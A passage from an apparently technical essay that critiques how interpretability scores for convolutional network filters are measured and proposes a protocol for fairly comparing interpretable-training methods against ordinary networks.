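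| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Average score | Different parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the method | head, 0.5 | torso, 0.5 | legs, 0.5 | tail, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| After | torso, 0.8 | torso, 0.8 | torso, 0.8 | torso, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Something similar seems to have happened in the interpretable CNNs. When Zhang and colleagues labelled filters by hand, they assigned 75% of those in the horse network to the torso, 15% to the head and 10% to the feet. The bird network was more varied, with 37% on the torso, 21% on the neck, 19% on the head and the rest on wings, feet and tail. All these percentages are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that they labelled about 52 filters per network rather than the whole layer.

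If p_j is the share of filters on part j, the effective number of parts is

exp(−Σ_j p_j log p_j).

This gives 2.1 for horses and 4.9 for birds, but the average part interpretability of VGG-16 was nearly the same for both, at 0.795 for horses and 0.818 for birds. The paper doesn't state which architecture the hand labels belong to, but in all four architectures the horse score was at most about 0.09 below the bird score. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how many parts a layer covers.

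Having several filters detect the same part may not hurt the classifier, which might recognise a horse from its torso alone. In a compositional CNN this repetition is intentional, because the loss rewards similar filters within each group. With 512 filters in five groups, each group has about 100. If the method worked perfectly and each group detected one part, Network Dissection would find only about five unique detectors. That low count would correctly show that the layer distinguishes few parts, but it would not be evidence against the method.

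Shen and colleagues introduced diversity because earlier work had neglected this problem. Their score counts only pixels that at least 20% of the filters cover, so it doesn't measure how much the filters differ. If ten filters each cover a different tenth of the image, only 10% of the filters cover any given pixel, and the diversity is 0. If all ten cover the same half of the image, the diversity is 0.5.

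The 20% threshold suits a compositional CNN with five groups, because each group contains 20% of the filters on average. An interpretable CNN can spread its filters over many small spots without reaching 20% anywhere. Its low diversity therefore results partly from how the score treats small active regions. A better measure of variety would be the effective number of parts, or the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

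### Scoring what the loss rewards

A training method is almost certain to improve a score that measures the same thing as its loss. Semantic purity is the clearest example, because the filter loss directly rewards activity close to the peak. The gates push each filter towards one class, which raises the mutual information score. Miličević and Grbić train the network to draw together images of the same class and then report that these images form tighter clusters.

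Such results show that the training worked and, on new images, that its effect generalises. They don't show that the filters became easier to understand, because a filter may satisfy the loss in an unintended way. For example, if 100 filters in a compositional CNN all responded to the same mixture of heads and legs, they would be perfectly similar, and the loss would be just as low as if they all responded to heads.

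Agreement can even follow from the network's design. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) proposes a network and proves that its last feature maps are identical to Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the regions that support a class. It then compares the two kinds of map throughout the network, including the last layer, where they must agree. The comparison is more informative in earlier layers, but it uses the average over feature maps, which could match a Grad-CAM map even if every filter were polysemantic.

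Some scores are more circular than others. Zhang and colleagues compute part interpretability with outlines of parts that the network never saw in training, so a higher score is better evidence than higher purity. The score is still not fully independent of the loss, because a single compact peak is more likely to fit inside one part. Shen and colleagues' inconsistency score also uses outlines that the loss does not use, and it would detect the group of filters for heads and legs.

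Concept whitening lies in between. It trains a channel to respond to aeroplanes and tests it on new pictures of them, so a high AUC is expected. Chen and colleagues compare this channel with the best filter in an ordinary network, which had no such training. The comparison shows that concept whitening collects information about a concept in one channel better than ordinary training does, but it provides no evidence about channels without an assigned concept. The activation AUC also barely falls when a concept's label is too narrow, so we might not learn from it that the "airplane" channel responds to other things that fly.

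One of Chen and colleagues' controls addresses circularity more directly. They trained another ResNet-18 with batch normalisation and an additional loss that taught it to classify the same concepts, then divided the similarity between different concepts by the similarity within a concept. The average ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network, 0.85 with the additional loss and 0.35 with concept whitening, so concept labels alone don't explain the improvement. But whitening removes correlations between channels by definition, so it should reduce similarity somewhat in any case.

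### Useful tasks or a shared score?

Critics argue that interpretability scores matter only if they predict something useful. Räuker and colleagues' survey of interpretability methods calls for research to focus on tools that help engineers find and fix faults in networks. Ranka and colleagues give a concrete reason to doubt scores for single units. Their training concentrated the causes of a transformer's answers in clusters of units, but the scores for single neurons did not improve. They conclude that these scores fail to measure a real gain in interpretability. The scores may instead have been right, because the network could have become easier to analyse by cluster without its single neurons becoming clearer.

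*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests usefulness directly. It amplifies filters that its analysis links to a class, to try to make the network answer with that class. With amplification by factors of 30, 50 and 70, this worked in 76.3% of 270 attempts. Randomly chosen filters never worked in one run, but worked 6.7% of the time on average over three random seeds. The selected filters did much better either way, so the analysis does identify filters that affect the answer. But a single seed can be misleading, since 0% would suggest that random filters have no effect.

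*LMPNet* needs consistent filters to find recurring points on an object without labels for those points. If a filter responds to different parts in different images, the points will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could use one filter's highest activation to distinguish images of birds from other images. In VGG-16, average accuracy was 72.1% for ordinary filters and 82.4% for interpretable ones.

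A filter can do well at a task even if people can't understand it. For example, a filter that responds to both cat heads and legs could recognise cats at least as well as one that responds only to heads, but may be harder to understand. Each task also favours certain kinds of filter, so if every paper chose its own task, the results would be no easier to compare than they are now.

The main argument for a shared automatic score is that it would make training methods easier to compare. Researchers can apply Network Dissection to any convolutional layer, using the same images and cut-off, with little effort. This also makes it practical to train several networks and add controls. Shen and colleagues decided against using Network Dissection because they had not designed their filters to detect colours or materials. That is reasonable, but they could have used only its labels for objects and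 parts. Zhang and colleagues call the choice of score an open problem.

The two views are compatible if researchers use the shared score to compare methods, and a task or human test to check what the score means and whether anyone benefits when it improves. The shared score is still needed because an improvement on one task alone would not show how a method compares with others.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

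A fair comparison would avoid these faults with a fixed procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network and one with the new method on the same varied images, such as ImageNet or Places365. Use the same starting weights, training time, frozen layers and number of filters. Include at least one residual network. If the method adds a layer or a mask, train further controls with only that addition.

2. Match the accuracy. Train the new method at several strengths and use the strongest one whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the ordinary network's. If no setting achieves this, plot the score against accuracy for both methods instead of reporting a single pair of networks.

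3. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds. If the score varies by a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is s·√(2/n) for n seeds each. Khan and colleagues found variations of about 4% and 8% in their counts of interpretable filters. With five seeds, the standard errors would be 2.5% and 5.1%, so a difference of 5% would still be uncertain. With 20 seeds, they would fall to 1.3% and 2.5%.

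4. Score the same layer in both networks before any mask, using a measure that is not part of the loss. For a method that rewards one peak, this could be the correlation between activations and concept labels. Publish the cut-offs, the score of every filter and the number of different concepts, so that readers can recognise duplicated filters.

5. Rotate the activations of the scored layer at random and compute the score again. Suppose the ordinary layer has 40 unique detectors and 8 after rotation, while the new method has 60 and 28. Random mixtures have then gained as many detectors as the filters have, so the method has not improved the alignment of concepts with single filters. If the new method has 60 and 8, it has.

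6. Test randomly chosen filters from both networks on people who don't know which network a filter comes from. The two-image test could use 84 filters per network and 30 answers per filter, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. At an accuracy of 80%, random error in 2,520 answers adds only about 0.8 percentage points to the uncertainty of the average, although differences between filters add more. The test should include images from the 95th percentile of activation as well as the extremes, and a control that measures how often people succeed by elimination. For methods that train filters to follow parts, people should also point to where they expect a response.
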